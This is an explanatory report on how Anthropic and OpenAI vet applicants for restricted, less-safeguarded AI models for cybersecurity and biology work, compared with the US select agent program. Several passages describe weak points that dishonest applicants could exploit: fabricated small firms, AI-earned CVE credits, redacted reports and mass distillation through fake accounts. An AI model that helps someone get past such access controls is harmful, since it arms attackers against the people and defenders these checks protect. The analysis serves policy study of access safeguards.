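# How to vet recipients of restricted frontier AI models

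## What vetting has to establish before a restricted model is shared

A restricted model is an AI model, or a version of one with fewer safeguards, that its developer offers only to approved recipients. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse or block dangerous requests. A recipient may be a company, a university, a government team or a single researcher. Vetting means deciding who becomes a recipient, and most of it has to happen before anyone can see how the applicant uses the model.

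Sharing restricted models with vetted recipients is a recent practice. OpenAI opened a pilot for cybersecurity work in February 2026, which it announced in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*. In April, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing to a limited group of companies that defend or run critical software. Organizations spent the next two months lobbying for admission, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, and by early June Anthropic had expanded access to more than 200 companies and governments.

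### The same model with different safeguards

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. They are the same underlying model at the same price, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Any paying customer can use Fable. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect signs of misuse, monitor Fable for requests about cybersecurity and biology. Many of the requests they flag go to a less capable model instead, as Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains. Mythos is for cyberdefenders and life scientists who have passed a verification program, and its safeguards are looser in the recipient's own field.

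Approval changes which requests the model will answer, not how capable it is. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards were triggered. Approval also lifts only some restrictions. A recipient approved for security work is still subject to all the biology safeguards, and extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data remain forbidden to everyone.

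Some professionals, though, need to make the blocked requests to do their jobs. Their work is dual use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. Anthropic blocks most cybersecurity work on its publicly available models because the ability that lets a security team find and fix a flaw also helps an attacker exploit it, according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Before deciding how urgently to repair a flaw, a defender often has to prove that it is exploitable by writing a working exploit, as an intruder would. When Anthropic loosened Fable's filters in September 2026, it let the model search for software vulnerabilities. It still diverted exploit writing and penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find the weak points) to its less capable Opus models, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*.

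Biologists have the same difficulty. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. Scientists must grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, began by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. In June 2026, Anthropic tested how well several models could predict the effect of a genetic change on the assembly of a virus's outer shell, for a kind of virus that carries gene therapies into the body. Its Mythos-class models did better than specialized protein models, without explicit training for the task. The company saw promise for gene therapy in the result, but also a risk that the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

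A filter can check only what the user types, and honest and malicious users may type the same words. OpenAI gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", a request that could come before a patch or a break-in. The two cases differ in who is asking, for whom, and with whose permission. A developer that wants to serve only the honest user has to find this out by some means other than reading prompts.

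### Served access and possession of the weights

How much vetting must achieve on its own depends on what the recipient receives. With served access, the model runs on servers operated by the developer or a cloud partner, and the recipient sends requests over the internet and receives only the answers. The developer can keep records, apply filters and close the account. Anthropic, for example, retains traffic for Mythos models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, though some customers are exempt. The developer can also suspend access for everyone at once. Anthropic did this with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after launching them in June 2026, and later restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations with the US government's approval.

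Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves, and they are stored in a very large file. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model privately, with only the filters they choose to install and no logs that the developer can read. They can train it further until it stops refusing requests. They can also make more copies, and the developer has no technical way to recall them. Cancelling a license changes the holder's legal position but does not delete the file.

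A developer can therefore approve served access provisionally and limit that access after discovering a mistake, but a decision to hand over weights has to be right on the day of the transfer. Mythos and the other restricted versions discussed so far are all served models.

Hosted access is only partly reversible, so it differs less from sharing weights than it first appears to. Closing an account does not erase an exploit that the user has already saved. A user can also distill the model, which means asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic says that distillers often work on an industrial scale, through thousands of fake accounts, and that the copied capabilities could then be released without adequate safeguards. Distillers get an imitation of the model rather than its weights, but, as with shared weights, the developer cannot switch it off.

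### Whom an approval covers

A single approval can reach four parties, and a developer that checks one of them learns little about the others. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as it stood in December 2026, shows the four fairly clearly.

The organization applies once, under its legal name and business registration number. Its approval does not carry over to its other Anthropic accounts. The administrator submits the application, then chooses which colleagues get access and adds them to a role or workspace. The individual user writes the requests. The organization's customers may receive work done with the model or use a product built on it.

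The administrator has an important role because, once Anthropic has verified the organization and the person applying, the administrator can add users without a new application. For the more permissive levels of access, these users must belong to the team named in the application, and everyone added must meet the security requirements. On Anthropic's Team plan, every user in the organization gets access. A developer may therefore have vetted a firm with some care and still know almost nothing about the employee using the model, relying instead on the firm to vouch for them. This problem does not arise when a researcher applies alone, because the applicant, administrator and user are the same person.

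By default, Anthropic permits recipients to use the model only on their own code, products and infrastructure, and it must separately approve each service they want to sell. The easiest services to approve are those in which the recipient's staff run the model and give the customer a finished report, so the customer never writes a prompt or sees raw output. Anthropic was not yet accepting applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves, which makes sense because nobody has vetted those customers.

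### Five questions and the threats behind them

Vetting has to establish five things about any party. Each corresponds to a different way someone could obtain a model they should not have.

| Question | Threat |
|---|---|
| Who is the applicant? | An impostor, using a false or borrowed identity |
| Does a disqualifier apply? | A known offender |
| Is the work legitimate? | A false purpose, presented by a real applicant |
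| Are the people reliable? | An insider: someone with approved access who misuses it or helps others to |
| Will access stay with them? | Diversion to someone not approved, or theft |

The developer has to establish identity first, because the other checks depend on it. A search of criminal records under a false name will find nothing. Anthropic asks people who apply as individuals for a physical government document, rejects photocopies, scans and digital IDs, and may ask for a live selfie. An impostor posing as an organization can invent a company or claim to speak for a real one. Asking for a registration number gives some protection against invented companies, although registering a real one is not hard. The developer also needs evidence that the applicant belongs to the company, such as an email address at the company's own domain. Applicants who reach Claude through a cloud provider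 run a command that shows they administer the company's cloud account, which is harder to fake than a letterhead.

A disqualifier is a fact, such as a serious conviction, that bars a person from access by rule. Such rules are quick to apply and treat applicants alike, but they miss first-time offenders, who have no record. For its more permissive levels of access, Anthropic has organizations attest that they carry out background checks, so the employer both runs the check and decides what to do about anything it finds.

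Whether the work is legitimate depends on what the model's help will finally be used for (the end use) and who will finally use it (the end user). Legitimacy is easier to check in security testing, where an intrusion is a crime unless the system's owner has agreed to it. Anthropic therefore asks companies that test their own systems by attacking them to confirm that someone with authority over those systems authorizes each test in advance. Biology has no equivalent owner whose consent would show that the work is legitimate. Legitimacy there depends largely on what the scientist later does with the result, and Anthropic warned in August 2026 that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. A false purpose is probably harder to expose in a laboratory than in a penetration-testing firm.

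The insider is hard to catch because he may have answered every earlier question truthfully. Vetting therefore needs a suitability assessment, a judgment of whether a person is trustworthy and stable enough for access, as well as a check for disqualifiers. It also needs continuing evaluation, which means reviewing an approved person for as long as access lasts, because a researcher who deserved trust in March may by October be deep in debt, under threat, or furious with an employer.

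Diversion is the passing of a restricted item, or of access to one, from an approved recipient to someone not approved. A recipient may do this for money, as a favor, or because a government orders it. Someone with a stolen login can also take access without the recipient's cooperation. To prevent theft, Anthropic requires short-lived credentials and, for most recipients, login methods that resist phishing. To guard against the other routes, it has to judge the recipient's circumstances. In October 2026, Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program* listed the risk of diversion and the risk that someone could compel access among the grounds for refusal. Anthropic also promised there to be more cautious toward organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

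That October list had five grounds in all. The other three were the nature of the organization's work, whether Anthropic could verify it, and the level of access the organization wanted. All five describe the organization, and none covers an individual user's criminal record or personal reliability, so at admission the employer is mostly responsible for dealing with known offenders and insiders.

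Three US systems have dealt with these questions for decades, each with a different emphasis. The Federal Select Agent Program registers laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens and toxins, and the FBI checks anyone who will have access to them against a list of legal disqualifiers. Nuclear reliability programs judge whether people in sensitive nuclear jobs are trustworthy and stable, and keep reviewing them while they hold those jobs. Export controls make the sale of sensitive goods abroad depend on who the buyer is and what the goods are for.

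### Wrongful approval and wrongful refusal

Vetting can err through wrongful approval, which admits an applicant who will misuse access, or wrongful refusal, which turns away one who would not. Both are mistakes about a person, whereas a classifier's mistake is about a single request. In August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 handed to a weaker model by about 85%, but that figure does not measure how well the company chooses recipients.

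Wrongly approving an applicant often does no more damage than wrongly refusing one, but the worst cases are far worse. Someone wrongly refused can still use the generally available model and, in Anthropic's cyber program, may reapply after seven days. The refusal also harms everyone who relies on software that the refused defender would have repaired. Anthropic made a similar trade-off when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, accepting many false alarms because misuse in that field could be catastrophic.

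Let *p* be the probability that an applicant will misuse access, *H* the harm if they do, and *B* the benefit if they don't. Approval is worthwhile on average only when (1 − *p*) × *B* is greater than *p* × *H*, that is, when *p* is below *B* / (*B* + *H*). If the harm would be 999 times the benefit, the probability of misuse must be below 1 in 1,000.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that five of 1,000 applicants intend misuse, and that vetting catches four of them while wrongly refusing 5% of honest applicants. It turns away about 50 honest applicants to stop four dishonest ones. One of the 946 it admits is dishonest, which is slightly worse than 1 in 1,000, so the pool narrowly fails the test even with rather good screening.

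The developer could screen harder and refuse more honest people, or it could reduce *H*. If logging and a quick cut-off halved the harm that a bad recipient could do, the tolerable risk would rise to about 1 in 500 and the same pool would pass comfortably. The tolerable risk also rises when comparable models are free to download, because an attacker then gains less from a restricted one. In February 2026, OpenAI was already expecting cyber-capable models with downloadable weights. A developer that hands over weights gives up the logging and the cut-off, so an applicant who is acceptable for served access may be unacceptable for a copy of the model.

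## How OpenAI and Anthropic decide who is admitted

Anthropic chose the first recipients of a Mythos model itself. In early April 2026, it gave Claude Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organizations, including Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing*. Vetting such a group is fairly easy because organizations like Microsoft are well known and clearly have software to defend. By December, a freelance researcher with a passport and a paid Claude subscription could apply for a Mythos model, and Anthropic aimed to answer within two days.

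### From chosen partners to open application

On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organizations based in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). They included suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications, and many vendors whose code runs inside other organizations' systems. NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

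Anthropic chose these partners because of the damage an attack on them could do. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. In the calculation of wrongful approval, that estimate bears on *B*, the benefit of giving access to an honest recipient. A large *B* raises the probability of misuse that a developer can tolerate, but it is not evidence of how likely misuse is. A water utility may employ as many engineers whose debt or anger could lead them to misuse the model as any other organization.

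Hand-picking was also slow. In June, Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced cyber capabilities. It had admitted about 200 organizations in two months, and at that pace admitting 100,000 would have taken more than 80 years.

In August, Anthropic gave more defenders indirect access to Mythos 5. Customers on its Enterprise plan could have the model scan their code for flaws and suggest patches, but they could not prompt it themselves. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behavior occurs when users have direct access, because a malicious user can then try to steer the model toward harm. Removing direct access reduces *H*, the harm that a bad customer can do, so the developer doesn't need to know as much about each customer. Some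 risk remains, because a list of flaws would still help someone who had uploaded stolen code.

Defenders who needed to direct the model themselves still had to get approval. Anthropic had been running Glasswing alongside an older Cyber Verification Program, which gave vetted security teams looser safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models. On October 6 it merged the two into a program with three tiers, all of which include Mythos, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Glasswing members, whom Anthropic had selected largely for the importance of their software, moved into the tier with the fewest restrictions and did not have to seek approval again for the current models.

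### Applying to Anthropic

Applicants first choose whether to be verified as a business or as an individual. Companies, universities, nonprofits and government teams count as businesses. Individuals include independent researchers, maintainers of open-source software, and bug bounty hunters, who look for flaws for rewards that companies advertise. Anthropic does not let applicants edit or withdraw an application after submitting it.

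The applicant also chooses a tier, and the tiers differ mainly in how much offensive work they allow. A red team tests a system's defenses by attacking it as a real intruder would, with the owner's permission.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Responding to break-ins, analyzing malware, building detection tools, sorting and validating reported flaws | Authorized penetration testing and red teaming, writing exploits and other offensive tools | Authorized attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
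| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Users | No default limit for organizations; individuals only for themselves | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Anthropic counts all of an organization's administrators toward the limits of 75 and 25. If an organization using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its limit, all of its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit.

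**Defense Access** requires little evidence. Applicants verify their identity, describe their security work, attest to some basic account security and accept the terms. When the tiers launched, Claims Journal described eligible researchers as having a record of reported vulnerabilities. By December, Anthropic was not telling Defense applicants to prepare such a record, though it did advise them to check that links to their bug bounty profiles worked.

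In two days, a reviewer can probably do little more than confirm who the applicant is and judge whether the description makes sense. Defense is therefore the easiest tier for a dishonest applicant to enter, and an organization that gets in can add as many users as it likes. The main protection is the tier's limited scope. It excludes exploit development and penetration testing, so Anthropic's classifiers should continue to block them.

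**Red Team Access** is for organizations whose work already includes attacking systems. All applicants must attest that they run background checks and meet stricter security requirements. The other evidence they must provide depends on the kind of applicant.

| Applicant | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Company with its own red team | Proof of a security program; the team's name, lead and approximate size; confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance; and one of the following: certified testers, published work, or a redacted report of an internal test |
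| Government red team | The same, without proof of a security program |
| Cybersecurity or penetration-testing firm | One of the following: authority to assign CVE numbers, full membership in FIRST, a recent CVE credit, or a testing accreditation |
| Smaller testing firm with none of those | Registration at least one year old; public information about its services; at least two certified testers; and a redacted contract document, a redacted test report or a client reference from the past 12 months |

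A CVE is a numbered entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, which credits the finder of each flaw. FIRST is an international association of teams that respond to security incidents. A company can prove that it has a security program by submitting the cybersecurity section of its annual report, a current certificate or report from an outside security audit, or evidence of a paid bug bounty program that has run for at least a year. Operators of critical infrastructure can instead cite a security obligation that applies to their sector, but they must also be listed in the sector's registry.

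Some of this evidence is much harder to fake than the rest. An accreditation means an outside body has examined the firm, and Anthropic can confirm it with that body. Anthropic asks for links to public registries where they exist and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. A redacted test report is weaker evidence because the redactions probably include the client's name, which a reviewer would need in order to check the report. The route for smaller firms looks the easiest to exploit, because someone could register a company, put up a website, hire two certified testers and wait a year. An intelligence service would have the patience to do this, though most criminals might not.

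The CVE credit used to be decent evidence of skill, because finding a new flaw in established software took some. But Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal, and Fable, Anthropic's public model, can now search for vulnerabilities too. A firm could probably use Fable to earn a credit, then cite that credit when applying for the restricted model. Even a credit earned without AI shows only skill, which a capable attacker also has.

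A testing firm that is granted Red Team Access still needs separate approval for client work. For each service, the firm explains how the service works and names a company officer who signs off on it. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week.

**Specialized Access** also requires an organization to show that it needs the access. It must show that it has authority to test systems such as power grids, flight systems or the networks banks use to pay each other, and describe the work it cannot do with Red Team Access. Operating a power grid is not enough to qualify, and Anthropic tells most grid operators to apply for Defense. Anthropic and the US government review each application together.

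The test of need is useful because even a fully trustworthy utility that wants help sorting through alerts gains little from the most permissive tier, while anyone who steals its credentials would gain a lot.

Anthropic grants applicants any lower tier they qualify for while it continues their review, which reduces the harm from slow reviews. This matters most for Red Team applications, which were taking longer than their two-week target in December because of high demand.

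### What a refused applicant can do

Applicants can reapply after seven days, and Anthropic recommends doing so when something has changed or they have stronger evidence. In the meantime, they keep any tier that Anthropic did approve.

Whether a second application can succeed depends on which ground in Anthropic's October list led to the first rejection. Better documents may fix a failure to verify the organization, and an organization that asked for too much access can accept a lower tier. But documents cannot change an organization's main business, and Anthropic warned that organizations may be ineligible if that business is not defensive. Documents also cannot change the law of the country where the organization operates, which might let a government compel it to hand over access, or the fact that most of its customers are military, intelligence or police agencies.

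An applicant refused because of one of those problems may not learn the reason. Under Anthropic's December instructions, applicants receive an email with a decision or a request for more information, but the instructions don't mention reasons for a refusal or a way to appeal. By then, the page also no longer listed the grounds for refusal. A security firm refused because of its country's laws could reapply every seven days with better certificates and never learn why it was refused.

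Anthropic has promised caution about military and intelligence work, which is well short of a ban, and the effect is hard for outsiders to predict. On November 30, the company opened Mythos 5.2 to verified US public-sector security teams through an Amazon cloud region built for government work, according to its announcement, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026). Approved customers there can use the model on work that falls under the US export rules for military technology. Booz Allen, a contractor that works mostly for the US government, had already used Mythos Preview under the earlier program. Anthropic may well treat a contractor to an allied government the same way, but its published criteria do not settle the question.

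### Applying to OpenAI

OpenAI introduced two tiers of access, Blue and Red, for its cybersecurity suite Daybreak in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code, analyzing malware and checking that patches hold, while Red is for authorized vulnerability research, exploit development and attack testing.

The tiers remove different kinds of safeguard. OpenAI screens requests with filters outside the model and also trains the model to refuse some requests. When OpenAI launched the tiers in August, the Blue tier removed the outside filters on GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, but left its trained refusals in place. The Red tier gave access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, a version of Sol trained to refuse less and to do better at some specialized security tasks.

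OpenAI measured the difference by giving the models requests for advanced offensive work, such as chaining exploits together or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95.0%. Because Blue barely changed what an attacker could get on this test, wrongly approving someone for Blue is a much smaller mistake than wrongly approving them for Red, and OpenAI can reasonably check Blue applicants less thoroughly.

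OpenAI has since released newer models, and approval for Blue does not loosen the restrictions on all of them. As of December, OpenAI gave approved recipients the following access.

| Model | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards, unless the organization also has Red | Fewer refusals |
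| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

Every organization with Red can use GPT-5.6 Cyber, but GPT-6 Cyber requires additional approval. OpenAI approves organizations one by one and verifies that they have the required security setup before turning the model on.

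OpenAI and Anthropic withhold different things from their lower tiers. Anthropic gives Defense recipients its most capable model but restricts the kind of work they can do with it. OpenAI loosens safeguards on its newest models only for organizations with Red. An independent researcher can use Mythos 5.2 with Defense-level safeguards, while the same person approved for Blue gets fewer refusals only on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and older models. Anthropic's approach gives small defenders more help, but it relies more heavily on classifiers to distinguish validating a flaw from weaponizing it, and the two can look much alike.

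Individuals, businesses and governments apply to Daybreak by separate routes. Any employee can start a company's application, but an administrator must approve and submit it. According to OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, applicants state early in the form whether they are a government body or directly support government work. OpenAI may then ask about the organization's security capabilities, its intended work and the account it will use, and can ask for more information after granting access. It tells applicants that it does not expect these measures, which work alongside its existing safeguards, to prevent all misuse.

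OpenAI weighs identity and trust checks, risk, the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. The last factor resembles Glasswing's focus on attacks that could affect 100 million people. This factor favors a firm that maintains widely used software over an equally honest one that protects a chain of dental offices. A contract with OpenAI does not guarantee admission.

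OpenAI requires individuals to be at least 18 and includes identity verification among its controls. Its main help page refers them to a separate troubleshooting page for the eligibility requirements. Unlike Anthropic's program page, it does not list which documents are accepted. In August OpenAI offered approved individuals both tiers, Blue and Red. By December individuals could apply only for Blue, although a few had Red as an exception.

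### Biology

Applicants for looser biology safeguards at OpenAI must apply through an organization. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers the company's general-purpose models. It directs organizations that need more capable biology models to explore access to GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's life sciences model. The person who signs the application must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and the research purpose must be consistent with the institution's mission.

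That last requirement works best for institutions with a history. A vaccine institute that wants help designing vaccines passes easily, but if it suddenly asks about the stability of aerosols, reviewers have reason to ask why. A new company has only the mission its founders wrote down, so a match between that mission and its stated purpose shows very little.

OpenAI also asks about protection against insiders. On the form, the institution attests that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls such as periodic access reviews and "background checks where appropriate", and a named person who monitors insider threats and oversees use of the program. The institution must tell OpenAI within 24 hours about any suspected misuse or unauthorized access. OpenAI treats false information on the form as a material breach of contract. Most customers also agree to cover OpenAI's costs if someone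 misuses their credentials and harms a third party.

These promises are more reliable from some applicants than from others. A university has money and a reputation to lose, and its legal department will probably read the terms before it signs. An impostor who expects to vanish after a month loses nothing by signing. Attestations can make a real institution more careful, but OpenAI has to check identity to catch impostors.

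OpenAI has also described a narrower route, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which appears to be older. It is for select institutions that already have service agreements with the company. Institutions request an application from their account representative, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls along with the intended use. Even approved institutions cannot get help with weapons. Requiring an existing contract gives OpenAI some knowledge of the applicant, but it excludes capable laboratories that buy their AI elsewhere.

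Anthropic started its biology program with a small group. In late August 2026, it said that it was working with the US government to give life scientists access to Mythos-class models and had enrolled the first participants, but it did not say how it had chosen them. Researchers outside the group had to use Opus models for biology and chemistry because Fable still blocked professional biology and drug development. By November, biologists who had passed the Life Sciences Verification Program could use Mythos 5.2.

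The August announcement also offered free and discounted Claude subscriptions to scientists. Applicants had to be principal investigators (the scientists who run laboratories) or the equivalent at an academic or nonprofit research institution. Once verified, they could add the other members of their laboratory. Passing this check did not exempt biologists from the Opus limit. Anthropic evidently considered a post at a real institution enough for a discount, but not for access to its most capable model with looser biology safeguards.

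### What the companies publish and what they leave to discretion

Anthropic publishes more than OpenAI about how an organization can qualify for cybersecurity access. A small testing firm can read Anthropic's list of acceptable evidence, see that it needs a second certified tester, hire one and apply. OpenAI's overview of Daybreak states exactly which models each tier can use, but it gives no comparable list and no target time for a decision, so a firm that reads the factors OpenAI weighs can still have little idea whether it would pass.

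Both companies keep the final decision to themselves. Anthropic says that matching a row in its evidence list does not guarantee approval, and OpenAI says that approval is not automatic. Neither explains how it weighs one factor against another. For example, a firm might have excellent accreditation but be based in a country whose government can compel companies to cooperate. The accreditation is a reason to admit it under Anthropic's evidence list, and the location is a reason to refuse it under Anthropic's October list, so a reviewer has to decide which matters more.

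Leaving reviewers some room for judgment makes sense because they will meet cases nobody foresaw, and because a government may warn a company about an applicant on condition that the warning stays secret. The burden falls mostly on honest applicants, who cannot tell a considered refusal from a mistake. The program pages also give no counts of applications, approvals or refusals, so outsiders cannot use them to judge whether either company is too strict or too lax.

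The usual objection to publishing criteria, that they tell an attacker what to fake, is weak for much of Anthropic's list. An attacker who knows that an accreditation will help must still satisfy the body that awards it. The objection is stronger for redacted reports and descriptions of work, which an applicant can invent. A developer could sensibly publish the kinds of evidence that outside bodies vouch for and keep private how it tests the rest.

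Vetting users is easier in cybersecurity, which already had accreditation bodies and public records of discovered flaws. OpenAI's stated requirements for biology access name no equivalent body or record, so its reviewers have to decide for themselves whether an institution's biology work is what it appears to be.

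## How the US select agent program approves holders of dangerous pathogens

US laboratories need the federal government's permission to hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents. The government approves the institution, each person who has access to the material, and each shipment from one laboratory to another, though it required none of these approvals in the mid-1990s.

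In May 1995, police in Ohio arrested Larry Wayne Harris, who had bought bubonic plague bacteria by mail from the American Type Culture Collection, which sells microbes to laboratories. A telephone operator there had alerted the authorities. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Man Arrested Buying Bacteria Through Mail*, Harris said he belonged to white separatist groups, and a search also found hand grenade triggers and homemade explosive devices. Prosecutors charged him with receiving stolen property, which carried at most 18 months in jail and a $2,500 fine. Federal law already made it a crime to hold a biological agent for use as a weapon, but not simply to own plague bacteria.

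Congress tightened control of dangerous pathogens in stages. A 1996 antiterrorism law led to a list of select agents and controls on shipping them, but laboratories that already had the agents and never shipped them did not have to register. After the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters of 2001, the USA PATRIOT Act barred certain "restricted persons" from possessing listed agents, according to a 2019 U.S. House of Representatives report. The act also made it a crime to hold any biological agent in a type or quantity that no peaceful purpose could justify. A 2002 bioterrorism law then required registration for possession itself and created the security risk assessment, the FBI's check for disqualifiers.

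The FBI could not check everyone in time. In November 2003 the government began issuing provisional approvals to people and institutions whose checks were still under way, according to CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2005). Without them, legitimate research would have had to stop until the FBI finished.

### What is on the list

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs the program for agents that threaten people, and the Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) runs it for agents that threaten animals or plants. They share responsibility for agents that threaten both people and animals. CDC's rules are in title 42, part 73 of the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR). APHIS has very similar rules in 7 CFR 331 for plants and 9 CFR 121 for animals.

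As of August 2026, the two lists in CDC's rules had 44 entries, including anthrax, Ebola, plague and ricin. Thirteen are Tier 1, a category CDC created in 2012 for the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and the most potential for mass casualties or other devastating effects (CDC, *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review*, 2012). The lists also cover genetic material that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus. A laboratory can ask CDC to exclude a weakened strain, but the exclusion lapses if anyone restores the strain's virulence.

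For some toxins, the rules apply only above a certain amount. A scientist can hold up to 1,000 milligrams of ricin, or one milligram of botulinum toxin, without registering. The supplier must instead vet the recipient by identifying them and documenting a legitimate need for the toxin, and must report any suspicious activity to CDC.

Laboratories can check the program's list of pathogens to see whether they need approval, but the program doesn't cover unlisted pathogens. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* notes that no other overarching federal law regulates laboratory safety and security with enforceable penalties. A privately funded laboratory working on an unlisted pathogen may therefore face very little federal oversight.

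### Registering the institution

An institution applies on a standard form, naming the agents it wants to hold and the work it plans to do with them. It must also submit its written plans for security, biosafety and emergencies, and resubmit them at each renewal or whenever the agencies ask. Inspectors may visit before the agencies decide whether to approve the application.

The resulting certificate covers one physical location, specific agents and specific activities, and lasts for at most three years. A university registered to study plague in one building must get an amendment approved before it starts work on Ebola there or moves the plague research across town. Even a registered laboratory needs separate permission for a few experiments, such as giving a select agent resistance to a drug when the agent is not known to acquire that resistance naturally and the change could make the disease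 harder to control.

Every institution must name a **responsible official**, who answers for its compliance. This person must have the authority to act for the institution and pass the FBI check. The official must be physically present at the site and cannot supervise by telephone or video instead. Each year, the official must ensure that someone inspects every room where the institution stores or uses select agents. If the official leaves, the institution must tell the government immediately, and it can keep working with its agents only if it appoints a successor who has passed the check.

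The FBI also checks private institutions and the people who own or control them. Outside higher education, this means anyone who owns at least half of the institution, or who manages its select agents or the staff with access to them. Government agencies and public universities are exempt from these checks, but the FBI still checks their responsible officials and laboratory workers.

Once an institution is registered, inspectors can arrive without warning and copy its records. The Federal Select Agent Program issued 164 final inspection reports in 2025, 88% of them within its target of 30 business days.

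When CDC released its draft select agent rules in December 2002, Brickley's *Sweeping controls on select agents* reported an estimate that they would affect more than 1,500 institutions and cost each one $23,400 to $730,400. By 2024, only 230 institutions were registered. The difference may be partly due to error in the estimate, and partly due to laboratories deciding that keeping their samples didn't justify the paperwork.

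### The FBI's check of each person

Anyone with access to a select agent needs individual approval. The rules count the ability to gain possession of an agent as access, so a technician with a key to the freezer needs approval even if she never opens it. Cleaners and repair workers without approval need a continuous escort wherever they could reach an agent.

Each person sends identifying information to the FBI, which looks for the disqualifiers in section 175b of the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. That law bars anyone who:

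- is under indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison;
- has a conviction for such a crime;
- is a fugitive from justice;
- unlawfully uses a controlled drug;
- is in the United States illegally;
- has been ruled mentally "defective", in the law's wording, or committed to a mental institution;
- is a national of a country that the US government lists as a sponsor of terrorism, unless they are a permanent US resident, or acts for such a country's government;
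- has a dishonorable discharge from the US armed forces; or
- belongs to a terrorist organization or acts for one.

If any of these applies, the government must refuse. It may also refuse someone whom a law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of terrorism, knowing involvement with a violent organization, or being an agent of a foreign power. Finally, it may refuse anyone when this is necessary to protect public health and safety.

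The check is a database search. The agriculture half of the 2002 law requires the Attorney General to search criminal, immigration, national security and other electronic databases for the "sole purpose" of finding out whether a person falls into one of the listed categories. The check does not involve interviewing colleagues, examining debts or asking why the person wants to work with the pathogen. It may well miss even some of the listed disqualifiers, such as illegal drug use by a scientist who has never been caught.

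The disqualifiers are also crude. The law sets no time limit on convictions, so a fraud conviction from 30 years ago can keep a microbiologist out. None of the disqualifiers covers a scientist who has begun talking about revenge.

Registration would probably have been a bigger obstacle to Harris than the FBI check. Under today's rules, a supplier could not have sent him plague bacteria unless he had a registered laboratory, whatever his record. Membership of a white separatist group alone would not have disqualified him, although it could have led to a refusal if the authorities suspected the group of violence.

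A drafting error can weaken even a simple list of disqualifiers. In 2004, Congress tied the criminal ban on restricted persons to the agents listed in sections 73.4 and 73.5 of CDC's rules. When CDC reorganized those rules in 2005, it put the agents that threaten only people, including Ebola and ricin, in section 73.3. Read literally, the ban then excluded those agents until 2019, when Congress changed the law to refer to part 73 as a whole.

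### Extra checks for Tier 1 agents

For Tier 1 agents, the institution must also assess each person's suitability itself before giving them access, and keep monitoring them afterward. Its procedures must include ways for staff to report problems, their own or a colleague's, that could affect a person's ability to work safely with the agents or protect them from theft. The institution must train staff in these procedures and hold an annual briefing on recognizing insider threats.

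The regulation requires the institution to "describe procedures" for the assessment, but does not prescribe an interview, a credit check or a psychological test, and sets no passing standard. One laboratory might question former supervisors closely while another has applicants fill in a form, and both could show an inspector a written procedure.

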